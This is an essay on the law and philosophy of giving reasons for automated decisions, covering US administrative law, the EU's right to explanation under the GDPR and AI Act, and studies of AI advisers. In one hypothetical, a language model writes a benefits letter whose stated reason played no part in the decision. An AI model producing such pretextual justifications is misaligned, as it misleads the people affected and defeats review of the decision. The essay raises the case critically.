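The evidence came largely from more than 12,000 pages of internal documents. Ross had started work on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was thinking about voting rights. His policy director didn't know why Ross wanted the question but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". The director tried to get the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office to request the data, but neither did. The Department of Justice showed interest only after Ross himself contacted the Attorney General, and its formal request drew heavily on material from Ross's staff.

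Roberts stressed that officials may have political motives and may leave some of their reasons unstated. Courts normally don't inquire into officials' thinking without strong evidence of bad faith. But the only reason Ross gave did not seem to explain his decision. Roberts wrote that agencies must give genuine reasons, which courts and the public can examine, and that accepting contrived ones would defeat the purpose of requiring them.

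Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted that the agency's stated reason, though adequate, was sincere. He feared that opponents of any policy would now accuse officials of pretext and demand their internal papers. This is a serious drawback of the ruling, and it helps explain why Roberts called the circumstances unusual.

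The ruling, issued on 27 June 2019, left Ross free to try again with a real reason. But the Congressional Research Service pointed out that time was short, because the government had said it must finish the questionnaire by the end of that month. The government gave up in July and the 2020 census did not ask about citizenship, so sending the decision back had a practical effect.

### Mistakes that made no difference

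The harmless error rule prevents judges from setting aside a decision over a mistake that did no harm (*Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions*, The Regulatory Review, 2025). Roberts applied it in the census case to a complaint about Ross's reports to Congress, reasoning that even if Ross had announced the question in the wrong report, he had still told Congress about it and explained it.

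The rule is harder to apply when the mistake is in the reasoning, because an agency can nearly always claim that it would have reached the same result for a better reason. In the SEC's case, that claim would have been true. A post on Notice & Comment, a blog about administrative law, describes how the Supreme Court long avoided the conflict between *Chenery* and the harmless error rule. In 2009, the Court did not cite *Chenery* when it told judges to apply the harmless error rule to agencies, and in 2023 it insisted on *Chenery* without mentioning harmless error.

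The justices finally discussed the two rules together in a case about flavoured e-cigarettes, which SCOTUSblog's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* summarises. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not considered the marketing plans that companies submitted before refusing to let them sell new products. This mistake may have been harmless. According to WLF's *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, L.L.C* (2025), a note from a group that had supported the companies in court, the FDA had read practically identical plans from other manufacturers and turned those manufacturers down too.

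In April 2025, the Court unanimously told the appeals court to reconsider whether the error was harmless, but did not fully settle how to decide that question. The Regulatory Review reports that a decision may stand if the mistake had no bearing on its procedure or substance. But showing that the agency would have reached the same result is not always enough.

The law in England and Wales gives more weight to the result. Since 2015, the Senior Courts Act has required judges to refuse a remedy if it is "highly likely" that the outcome would not have been substantially different without the mistake. They may still grant one, but only for reasons of exceptional public interest. Under this test, the managers in *Chenery* might well have lost in 1943, since the SEC was evidently determined to deny them the profit.

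The English rule saves public bodies from repeating decisions needlessly. But it makes judges predict how an official would have used a power that is the official's, not theirs, and they can be wrong. The English judge Robert Megarry remarked in *John v Rees* (1969) that the law has many examples of cases that seemed open and shut but were not.

### An automated decision by a public body

The American rulings support the principle that a bad reason for a decision does not matter much if the law allows only one answer and a court can work it out. But if the law lets an official choose, the official's own reasons must support the choice, and the reasons on record must be genuine.

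Suppose a federal agency uses an opaque program to run a home-care scheme. By law, everyone over 70 with an income below $1,500 a month gets a free weekly visit. The program turns down a 74-year-old woman because it has recorded her age as 47. Her income is $2,000, so a judge can see that she is not entitled to the visit anyway, and sending the case back to the agency would achieve nothing.

The law also lets the agency grant extra hours of care as it sees fit. The program gives the woman 10 hours a week, and the reason given in her letter is that her daughter lives nearby. Ten hours may be reasonable. But suppose the program had no information about the daughter, and a language model wrote the letter afterwards to fit the number, as such models can easily do. The stated reason played no part in the decision, so a judge who follows the census ruling should send the decision back to the agency.

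Leaving out the false reason would not be enough to save the decision. Congress gave the choice to the agency, and if no official considered how much care the woman needs, nobody with the authority to make that judgement has made it. The agency's lawyers can't make it in court, any more than the SEC's could. The case would be different if an official had read her file, treated the program's number as a suggestion and settled on 10 hours because of the daughter. The reason would then be the official's own, and the program's opacity would matter much less.

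An agency with 100,000 cases may not be able to afford this. Adopting a general rule could be cheaper, and Frankfurter wrote that the SEC's case would have been very different if the agency had done so first. The home-care agency could publish a rule about how illness, age and help from relatives affect the hours of care, and use software to apply it. It could not do this with an opaque program, because nobody could say what rule the program follows.

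In one respect, judges would have an easier job than they did with Ross, whose decision could not be rerun with different facts. An expert could change what the file says about the daughter, run the program again and see whether the number of hours changes. The agency would have to keep the version it used and let outsiders test it, a chance Loomis never had with COMPAS.

### The case for justification without explanation

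Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that people affected by an automated decision need a justification for it rather than an account of what produced it. By justification they mean good reasons for the decision, whether or not those reasons played any part in producing it.

They rely on a distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, John gives blood because he thinks he may have an infectious disease and knows that the blood service will test for it. His reason explains what he did but does not justify it, because he could have had a test at his doctor's without putting anyone else at risk. Someone else might give blood for a selfish reason even though there was an excellent reason to do so.

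Babic and colleagues think that explanation software is supposed to provide motivating reasons but cannot. One popular tool, LIME, builds a simple model that approximates the opaque model on cases similar to the one being explained, much as a straight line can follow a curve for a short distance. The explanation a person receives then describes the simple model, which did not make the decision.

They would give people normative reasons instead. Suppose a program puts a patient called Tom near the bottom of the queue for a kidney. To justify this, people, not software, would have to consider how badly he needs the kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how many good years it would give him, compared with other patients. They might also insist that race must not count, whatever the consequences. It would be hard to justify a queue that put every white patient ahead of every Black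 patient if the Black patients were all young and otherwise healthy and the white patients were all older and in poor health.

Babic and colleagues argue that trust does not require understanding. They cite paracetamol, much as Alex London cited lithium, and stress that patients also rely on the bodies that approve medicines. They add that understanding a system can reduce trust in it. In their example, a simple, transparent program allocates organs fairly, except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. Patients who understood this program would trust it less. They conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

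The sports car example may support the other side. Patients would be right to distrust the program, but only because they had found out how it worked. If it were opaque, a hospital could justify most of the program's decisions by pointing to age and health, and a patient might never learn that he had lost his place because of his car.

### Good justifications for forbidden grounds

Babic and colleagues also draw an analogy to the courts. An appeal judge examines the reasons a trial judge gave and does not ask about the actual motives of that judge, who might be a former prosecutor sympathetic to the police. This describes most appeals fairly, but the analogy works best for questions like Gowran's, where the appeal court can check the answer itself. Deciding who should get a kidney involves a policy choice, so it is more like the SEC's case. And in the census case, a majority of the Court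 found the decision reasonable, yet the Court still sent it back because the stated reason was not the real one.

They do allow for extreme exceptions, such as evidence that the trial judge took a bribe. But a judge who took a bribe can still reach a fully justifiable judgment. If the bribe matters anyway, then the cause of a decision must sometimes matter even when the decision is justifiable, and it is hard to see why racial bias should be treated differently.

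The risk is greatest when several decisions would be justifiable. Suppose Tom is slightly younger than another patient, who has waited slightly longer. A hospital could defend putting either first. If the program always puts the white patient first in such close cases, the hospital can truthfully cite waiting time in one case and age in the next. Each justification shows that the decision was acceptable without explaining why the program chose it over the other acceptable one.

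Defenders of justification can reply that the pattern of decisions would reveal the program's bias, and Babic and colleagues want people to examine results across whole groups. If the white patient came first in all 100 close cases, nobody would believe it was chance. They also point out that a stated reason gives critics something to attack. A hospital that says it treats the poorest patients first has to defend that policy and would have to admit to changing it halfway through.

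Patterns help much less when a forbidden ground affects only a few people. Suppose the program moves patients down the queue if they have ever sued the hospital, and only three patients have. Comparing groups would not reveal this, and the hospital could probably justify all three places on medical grounds. The hospital could test for it by deleting the lawsuits from the records and running the program again, as long as nothing else in the records revealed them. This would show whether the lawsuits had affected the decision, though it would not explain the whole decision.

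## An automated credit refusal and the right to contest it

An expert can rerun a program with one fact changed to see whether that fact affected a decision, but only if the program's owner allows it. A woman in Austria, whom court papers call CK, had no such chance when a phone company refused her a €10-a-month contract. The company had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which found her not creditworthy enough. CK wanted to know why, and her case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court.

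### What the company told her

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) sets out the history. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that the logic was a trade secret and that it had already told her enough. It had told her that it gave "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data about her. In October 2019, a federal court ruled that this explanation did not let her understand how the company had arrived at its forecast.

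CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused, saying that Dun & Bradstreet had done its duty, although the company had told her nothing more since the ruling. She challenged that refusal in Vienna's administrative court.

That court noticed that the information Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK, including a score, showed that her credit standing was very good, yet the assessment the phone company used had rated her unable to afford €10 a month. The two scores may have come from different calculations, or the account of the weighting may have been wrong, but CK had no way to find out.

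The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought the company should disclose at least the data it had used about CK, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert thought the company should also list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information. The court asked the CJEU whether EU law required this much disclosure.

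### Scores and decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone, if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. Under Article 15(1)(h), they can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers had argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation.

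A credit agency can owe these duties even when it only supplies a score and a lender makes the final decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a man was unable to get credit because of his score from the German agency SCHUFA, which argued that the decision was the lender's. As the National Law Review explains, the CJEU disagreed, ruling that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, an applicant could ask only the lender for an explanation, and the lender may not know how the agency calculates its scores. The agency, which does know, would not have to explain them.

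The "draws strongly" test resembles the Wisconsin court's distinction between considering a COMPAS score and relying on it, and is similarly hard to apply. A lender that gives the score modest weight alongside other evidence could fall outside the rule, even if the score decides some close cases.

### What an explanation must contain

In February 2025, the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to an explanation. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to get the result. The main purpose is to let people use their right to contest the decision, which they cannot do fully without understanding the reasons for it.

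The word "actually" requires a faithful explanation, so a company could not satisfy the rule by giving good reasons that played no part in the decision, though Babic, Cohen and Savulescu would accept roughly that. If the real assessment of CK differed from the one she received, Dun & Bradstreet has to explain the difference.

The CJEU also ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A letter with a formula and 40 weights would be complete and accurate, but most people could not work out from it what had gone wrong. The complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse the company from giving an explanation. The person must at least be able to tell which of their data the company used.

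The judges suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. It describes a record, slightly different from the refused applicant's, that the model would have scored at or above the pass mark. For example, a bank might say that it would have approved a loan if the applicant had earned €200 more a month.

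To find a change that would have led to approval, the lender only needs to run the model on altered versions of the applicant's record, so this works even if nobody can follow the model's process. It also tests the model itself, whereas tools such as LIME describe a simpler approximation of it. But many different changes would usually have led to approval, and whoever writes the refusal letter chooses which to mention.

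### Secrets and other people's data

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a country may not decide the outcome in advance for all such cases. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the applicant sees.

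This puts CK in a better position than Eric Loomis, whose sentence the Wisconsin justices upheld without learning how COMPAS worked. A court could inspect the formula and compare it with what the company had told her. But she would have to trust the court's check, and the judges would probably need an expert to carry it out.

The right of access also has limits. The CJEU ruled in March 2026 that a company may refuse a request for personal data made solely to seek compensation for an alleged GDPR breach, according to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of ‘abusive’ request for access*.

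### A newer right that has yet to take effect

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people another right to an explanation. An organisation that makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. A lender could not avoid this duty by having an employee make the final choice, as it might avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. But the right covers only certain high-risk uses, and only decisions that seriously affect people in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published an argument that the right's practical effect may therefore be limited.

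For now, the right in Article 86 of the AI Act has almost no effect. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify AI systems as high-risk. For uses such as credit assessment, they will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The regulation did not change Article 86, so the article has formally applied since August 2026. But the right has no practical effect while no system counts as high-risk, as the European Commission's *Omnibus VII* (2025) noted when the delay was still a proposal. Even after December 2027, the Act will cover a system that was already in use only if its design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030. Anyone a lender turns down today therefore has to rely on the GDPR.

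American credit law requires lenders to give consumers the "principal reasons" for all adverse decisions, as the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh notes in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). An applicant doesn't have to show that a computer made the decision alone. But an applicant who is given a reason such as "too many recent moves" doesn't learn how many would have been acceptable.

### One refusal and three complaints

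The information a person needs depends on what they think is wrong with the decision. Suppose Nadia applies for a phone contract and an opaque model gives her 52 points, below the pass mark of 60. The model is accurate, and 90 of every 100 people it refuses would have failed to pay. Her record shows an unpaid bill, three changes of address in two years, and a home in a district where many customers miss payments. The company reruns the model, changing one fact at a time.

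| Change to Nadia's record | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | Refused |
| No unpaid bill | 63 | Accepted |
| One move instead of three | 61 | Accepted |
| A district with average payment rates | 58 | Refused |

Nadia may complain that the data are wrong, because the unpaid bill belongs to the previous tenant of her flat. To prove this, she needs to see the record and find out where the entry came from. Once the company deletes the bill, the model gives her 63 points and she gets her contract, without anyone having to understand how the model works. Loomis could also correct the facts about himself, but he couldn't find out whether a correction would have changed his score.

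She may instead complain that the rule is unfair, since she shouldn't be penalised for her neighbours' missed payments. The rerun is less helpful here. Changing her district would not have reversed the decision, so a letter that listed only the changes that would have done so wouldn't mention the district. Yet her district lowered her score by six points, and the same deduction would lead to the refusal of an applicant who would otherwise have scored 62.

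To make this complaint properly, Nadia needs to know that the district counts, how much it affects decisions across all applicants, and why the company thinks it should count. A regulator could measure this effect without examining the model's internals, by changing the district in 10,000 old applications and counting how many refusals became acceptances, but Nadia can't. The model's workings don't justify using the district, so someone at the company has to give a reason and defend it. "It makes our forecasts more accurate" is a reason, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks companies should not judge people by where they live.

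Finally, Nadia could complain that the rule is reasonable but does not fit her. She is a trainee doctor, and her hospital has moved her between towns on a steady salary. Every fact in her record is correct, and people who move often may miss more payments. But the model has no input for the reason for a move, so rerunning it gives 52 again.

A member of staff could recalculate the applicant's score as if she had moved only once, which would give 61. Whether that is sensible depends on why moves count against people. Her hospital contract addresses the concern if frequent movers tend to have unstable incomes, but not if they miss payments because bills go to old addresses. With an opaque model, nobody may know which explanation lies behind the pattern it has picked up. The employee would then have to set the score aside and decide from other evidence, such as her salary and her record of paying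 rent.

An opaque model therefore allows Nadia to correct her data and regulators to measure the effect of a suspect rule. It is much less helpful to someone who claims to be an exception. The model's accuracy does not refute that claim, because the same accuracy figure applies to all 100 people it refuses, including the ten who would have paid. Its accuracy is still a reason to be cautious about granting exceptions, since most people who ask for one would probably not have paid, and an employee who believed everyone would do worse than the model.

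### Acting for oneself within an institution

Vredenburgh offers a general argument for giving people like Nadia an explanation. It starts from Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest Josef K. and eventually execute him without telling him the charge. He doesn't know the rules, so he can't avoid punishment by obeying them, and he can't show that the authorities have made a mistake. He lacks what Vredenburgh calls "informed self-advocacy".

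People need to be able to influence the rules, plan their lives around them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. These abilities matter most in institutions that people cannot realistically avoid and that give others power over them. Vredenburgh argues that such institutions are neither fair nor legitimate without these abilities. For example, a punishment is hard to justify if the person had no chance to learn how to avoid it.

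Vredenburgh then has to show that people need explanations, not just evidence that something went wrong. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs with employers that used personality tests, and all of them rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family and would not know what to make of a red score. They would need the employer to explain what the test was supposed to measure and why that mattered for the job.

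The explanation can be general, without detailing each decision. Vredenburgh thinks people need an account of the rules and the reasons for them, plus facts about what tends to produce a good outcome. In Australia, a welfare program looked for overpayments by spreading a person's annual income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when they claimed benefits. The program would count $1,000 of income in every fortnight and calculate that they owed money. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could see the mistake in their own cases without an individual explanation.

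Many people would still need help, so Vredenburgh wants institutions to provide experts for free. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, people received notices that cited a "failure to cooperate", but no longer had a caseworker to tell them which form or signature was missing. Vredenburgh applies the same standard to human bureaucracies, which can be just as opaque.

*No right to an explanation* (Karlan and Kugelberg, 2025) argues that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no right to one. MINT Research's summary of the paper adds that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted. Nadia's wrong bill partly supports this, because she mainly needs a copy of her data and someone who will correct it. Vredenburgh also accepts that an explanation is useless without a way to appeal. But people who don't know why they were refused often can't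 tell whether an appeal is worth making, and without an explanation the complaint about the district would never get started.

The argument is weaker for a €10 phone contract than for a prison sentence, since Vredenburgh's right doesn't apply when little is at stake. CK could perhaps have tried another phone company. But if the same score also affects whether she can get a mortgage, its effect on her life is much greater than the loss of one phone contract.

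### Whether explanations improve decisions

Vredenburgh's argument would hold even if explanations did not improve accuracy. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, tries to make the case for explainability to people who care only about results. They usually compare the AI system's accuracy with a person's, but in high-stakes cases a person normally makes the final decision with the system's help, so the results depend on whether that person knows when to follow the system.

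People other than doctors also find this hard. In one experiment that Buijsman describes, participants had to spot fake hotel reviews. Those who worked alone were right 55.5 per cent of the time. Those advised by an AI system that was right 86 per cent of the time scored only 53.9 per cent. When the system disagreed with them, they kept their original answer in 72 per cent of cases. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job applicants. Those using a system that was 85 per cent accurate did worse than those using one that was 75 per cent accurate, apparently because they made less effort.

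An employee reviewing Nadia's appeal who sees only "52 points" and knows that the model is usually right has little reason to look further. If the employee also knows that her moves lowered her score by nine points, there is an obvious reason to ask about the hospital contract. Explanations can also help a company improve its model, because complaints are more useful when people can say what went wrong. If 50 trainee doctors make the same complaint, the company can add a question about the reason for moving.

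The experiments show that a more accurate system doesn't guarantee better decisions, but they don't show that explanations would solve the problem. Buijsman admits that today's explanations usually fall short, and so recommends changing the AI system's role so that people can explain the final decision without referring to the system. A lender could, for example, decide by published criteria and use an opaque model only to pick out applications that need a closer look. This would satisfy most of Nadia's complaints, but for a €10 contract the employee's time might cost more than the company would earn.

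### What explanations cost

The most obvious drawback is lost accuracy, which was also Alex London's concern about medical models. A simpler model may refuse more people who would have repaid, and most of them will never appeal. Vredenburgh acknowledges that complex models can help to distribute benefits fairly. But Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability, so the loss may be small or zero. The counterfactual explanation that the CJEU suggested doesn't require a simpler model. The loss arises mainly when people demand to know what a rule means, as Nadia does when she asks why moving counts against her.

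Applicants may also use explanations to game the system. If the company reveals that one change of address would have been acceptable, the next applicant can claim to have lived at their parents' address for the past two years. This raises the score without making the applicant more likely to pay. If enough people do it, the model will become less accurate, because a stable address will no longer predict payment as well as it did in the training data. Vredenburgh suggests telling people what helps customers keep up with payments, so that anyone who follows the advice becomes a better customer. That is good advice for next year's application, but it doesn't tell Nadia why this one failed. Some disclosures carry little risk of gaming, since she can't change her age and it isn't dishonest to prove that a bill isn't hers.

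False reassurance is the hardest harm to detect. Vredenburgh warns that a simplified account of a complex model can give people an illusion of understanding and so make unfair decisions easier to hide. A company could truthfully tell Nadia that she would have passed without the unpaid bill, and never mention the district. She might pay a bill she didn't owe and feel that the company had treated her fairly. Short, clear explanations carry more of this risk than formulas because they give an expert less to check. Dun & Bradstreet's statement about equal weighting was also short and clear, and CK had reason to doubt it only because it came with a very good score and she had just failed to get a phone.

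## AI advisers that recommend the right act for the wrong reasons

Dun & Bradstreet gave CK almost no reasons for its credit assessment. People who ask a chatbot for personal advice seldom have that problem, because it can give reasons for almost anything. Suppose a man asks whether to visit his father in hospital, and the chatbot tells him to go because his father might otherwise cut him out of the will. Visiting is probably right, but most people would find that reason repellent. He can ignore the reason and go anyway, but it is less clear whether he should ask the chatbot for advice again.

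### Three advisers and a birthday party

In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people care more about an adviser's decisions or its reasons. The 121 participants, from the US and the UK, first completed a questionnaire about their values, such as care for people close to them ("benevolence") and personal success ("achievement"). They then read eight everyday dilemmas, each setting two values against each other, with replies from three AI advisers. The researchers matched the advisers to each participant's values, so that one shared the participant's decision and reasons, another only the decision, and the third only the reasons.

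In one dilemma, the user's best friend, Maya, is anxious about the 30th birthday party she has planned for months. The user is burned out and behind on a major presentation for Monday. If participants scored higher on benevolence than on achievement, the researchers assumed that their values favoured going to the party. Those participants saw these replies, shortened here.

| What the adviser shares with her | Recommendation | Reason |
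|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | Go to the party | Maya has always supported you and should not face this milestone alone |
| Decision only | Go to the party | Going shows that you perform well under pressure, which helps your reputation |
| Reasons only | Stay at home | Caring for Maya means not turning up too exhausted to be warm |

Participants chose which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision. Forty per cent chose the adviser that shared only the participant's reasons, 29 per cent chose the one that shared only the participant's decision, and 31 per cent chose the one that shared both. The first adviser's lead over each of the others is unlikely to be due to chance.

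Park and colleagues suggest that people may want advice to offer them an alternative, provided it appeals to something they care about. That is plausible, but the researchers inferred each participant's preferred decision from the questionnaire and never asked participants what they would do. A participant who cared deeply about Maya might still have wanted to stay at home.

The choice of dilemmas may also have mattered. About 88 per cent of participants ranked concern for others above their own success and power. In the four dilemmas that set these values against each other, the adviser that shared only their reasons therefore usually recommended the more self-interested option on unselfish grounds. For example, it recommended taking a better-paid job at a company with questionable ethics in order to improve the company from inside. Participants preferred this adviser more strongly in these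 dilemmas than in the other four. Some may have liked hearing a respectable reason to do what suited them, although the study did not test this.

The adviser that recommended the right act for the wrong reasons did almost as well as the one that matched the participant completely. Participants may not have noticed the wrong reasons, so this result doesn't show that people are indifferent to them. When other readers checked the replies, they could usually identify the value behind a single reply. But when they compared two replies that recommended the same act, they rated the difference between the reasons at only 3.02 out of 5 on average.

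### From asking to delegating

Participants then considered using the same advisers for new tasks, without seeing what the advisers would do. For each of six tasks, such as apologising to a friend or choosing which job applicants should advance, they said which adviser they would consult and which they would allow to act for them. They could also let an adviser draft replies to five friends who had asked for advice. This time, they could refuse all three advisers.

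The earlier favourite lost its advantage on the new tasks. The gap between it and the fully matched adviser shifted by 12.9 percentage points in the latter's favour, although no adviser was reliably ahead. Participants refused every adviser in 12 per cent of choices about whom to consult, 27 per cent about drafting and 38 per cent about acting. The rise from 12 to 38 per cent is the most informative comparison, because those two kinds of choice involved the same tasks. The third of participants with the strongest priorities between the competing values refused every adviser in 41 per cent of drafting choices, compared with 16 per cent for the third with the weakest.

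It makes sense to care more about decisions when delegating, because someone who asks for advice can reject the recommendation and still learn from the reasons, whereas a friend who receives a bad apology gets only the result. But the change could also have occurred because participants could compare the advisers' actual replies in the first part and had only a recap of those replies for the new tasks. Every choice was also hypothetical.

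### Reasoning like the user

Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 150 people in the US about the reasoning of three AI systems and told them to assume that all three were equally accurate. One system could not accurately report how it reached its decisions. Another could, but its reasoning might feel "unfamiliar or foreign". The third also reported its reasoning accurately, and its designers had made it reason as a thoughtful, informed person would.

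About 87 per cent of participants could imagine a situation where they would prefer the human-like system. A statistically clear majority preferred it for five of 16 specific uses, including giving moral advice, allocating scarce medical treatment, deciding on bail or parole, and choosing military targets. Participants leaned towards the system with unfamiliar reasoning for fixing software, assessing investment risk and spotting card fraud. Many had no preference for weather forecasts and scheduling meetings.

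The descriptions made the human-like system more appealing, since few people would choose "foreign" reasoning over that of a thoughtful, informed person. Such a person also may not reason like the user. Later questions, about self-driving cars and kidney transplants, covered a system that decides as the user would with enough time and information. More than a quarter of participants called this essential, and about another quarter called it very desirable. Participants also rated how much various qualities would increase their trust, on a scale from 0 to 5. The rating for clear explanations was 0.80 points higher when the stakes were high than when they were low, but the rating for deciding as the user would was only 0.37 points higher.

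Keswani and colleagues argue that some people will refuse to let an AI system stand in for them unless it reasons as they do and explains itself faithfully, though they do not claim that AI should always reason as its users do. Familiar reasoning should be easier to follow, which helps users predict where the system will fail. In ethical matters, people may also want a delegate to act for reasons they consider right. Studies of military medics suggest that they tolerate some differences but not others. Medics would let colleagues who accepted somewhat more or less personal risk decide which casualties to treat first, but those who ignored group membership were often unwilling to delegate to someone who favoured patients from their own group.

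Keswani and colleagues respond to critics who think a system's performance should matter more than its process. They agree that accuracy is among the most important criteria, but point out that people may still refuse to use an accurate system. They also argue that neural networks represent ideas at a different level of abstraction from people, in response to the objection that these networks already think like brains. To address the concern that learning one person's reasoning would take too much data, they would start with narrow tasks and ask people for their reasons as well as their choices.

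Making a model reason like a human might also reduce its accuracy. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, tested this on two groups, of 15 and 40 people, who had chosen which of two patients should get a kidney. Their models first apply a person's simplifying rules to each fact about the patients, then combine the results. For example, one participant gave nearly the same weight to any number of dependants above zero, and considered the extra years of life from a transplant only when the patient had no dependants. The models predicted about 90 per cent of choices in both groups, at least as well as all ten other methods, so copying the form of human reasoning did not reduce accuracy in this test. But accuracy here meant predicting what a person would choose, so a perfectly accurate model of someone who allocated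 kidneys badly would also allocate them badly.

The most serious difficulty for the proposal is that an AI delegate may share its user's blind spots. Keswani and colleagues imagine a hiring manager who claims to value a range of educational backgrounds but keeps choosing graduates of elite universities. They would have the system point out the conflict and ask the manager how to resolve it. That may correct the manager's bias, but only if the manager would disown it. A delegate with the same blind spots is also a poor check on its user, much as a second copy of a program that reads mammograms cannot catch the first copy's mistakes.

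### When explanation costs accuracy

Keswani and colleagues removed the conflict between reasoning and results by stipulating equal accuracy, whereas earlier surveys made people choose between the two. In the seven studies reported in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022), the 2,475 participants generally rated it important that people could understand an AI system's decisions, especially when the stakes were high or the system allocated something scarce.

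Two of the studies then asked participants to set a slider between a completely accurate system that nobody could explain and a completely explainable one that was not at all accurate. On average, they favoured accuracy, including in a representative US sample of 1,344. They favoured it more when stakes were high or resources scarce, the same conditions that had made them value explanations most, though these shifts were very small in the larger sample. The instructions defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which may have made it sound more attractive.

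Preferences were more balanced when the choice was more realistic. In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025) asked 468 people to choose a system for an organisation. The options were 75 per cent accuracy with full transparency, 85 per cent with partial transparency, and 95 per cent with none. The average choice was almost exactly the middle option. The odds of favouring accuracy were nearly twice as high in medicine as in hiring or credit scoring.

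These results are compatible with those of Keswani and colleagues. People may prefer familiar reasoning when it doesn't reduce accuracy, and give up some familiarity or some accuracy when they can't have both. But preferring familiar reasoning doesn't justify relying on it. A patient might feel happier with a friendly explanation from a system that gives worse diagnoses, but Alex London would still urge the hospital to use the more accurate system. People's preferences do matter in deciding who should advise them about their own lives, because they have a right to choose their advisers, even though they can choose badly.

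It is also hard to say what trading away accuracy would mean for moral advice. Later events can show that a diagnosis was wrong, but nothing that happens after Maya's party will prove whether the user should have gone. Keswani and colleagues, in their questions about self-driving cars and kidneys, defined accuracy as how well the system's decisions match those the user would make with enough time and information. By that definition, an accurate adviser would give callous advice to a callous user.

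### The honest shopkeeper

Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone, even a child, the same fair price because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Kant holds that the shopkeeper does what duty requires, but that his conduct has no moral worth because he doesn't act from duty. The shopkeeper resembles the stopped clock at 9:12, since his motive leads to the right act only while honesty is profitable. He might overcharge a tourist who can't count the local coins and will never return.

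Many philosophers find Kant's standard too strict, because it seems to deny moral worth to someone who helps a neighbour out of kindness. Nomy Arpaly and Julia Markovits have defended a more generous view, on which an act has moral worth if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. Arpaly's best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is theft. Huck deserves credit if he is moved by Jim's humanity, even though his account of what he is doing is badly wrong. An AI adviser's explanation may likewise be poor evidence of what produced its advice, and the actual reasoning may be better or worse than the explanation suggests.

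Moral worth concerns how much credit a person deserves for an act. The child in Kant's shop gets the right change whatever the shopkeeper's motive. This is why people can accept a correct diagnosis from a strange program more easily than a strange reason for visiting a dying father. A patient wants to know what is wrong, and any reliable method will do. The son presumably wants to be a good son as well as to visit, and he can't be one by going out of concern about the will, as the chatbot suggested.

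### Taking someone's word about right and wrong

If an adviser gives no reasons, or the user ignores them, the user is relying on its word alone. Philosophers call this moral deference, and many find it more troubling than trusting a doctor or a map. Alison Hills gave an influential explanation in 2009, using the example of Eleanor, who realises that eating meat raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, Eleanor asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know this. But Eleanor doesn't understand why it is wrong, so she couldn't explain it or work out what to do about leather shoes. She also can't act for the reasons that make it wrong, so her conduct lacks moral worth.

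Sarah McGrath has pointed out that moral experts are hard to identify. Anyone can compare a forecaster's predictions with the weather, but to check whether an adviser is reliable about right and wrong, people mostly have to use their own moral judgement, which is what they hoped to improve by asking. This is a particular problem for AI advisers, because the usual reason to trust an opaque system is its record of correct results, and people can't establish that record unless they can score the results independently.

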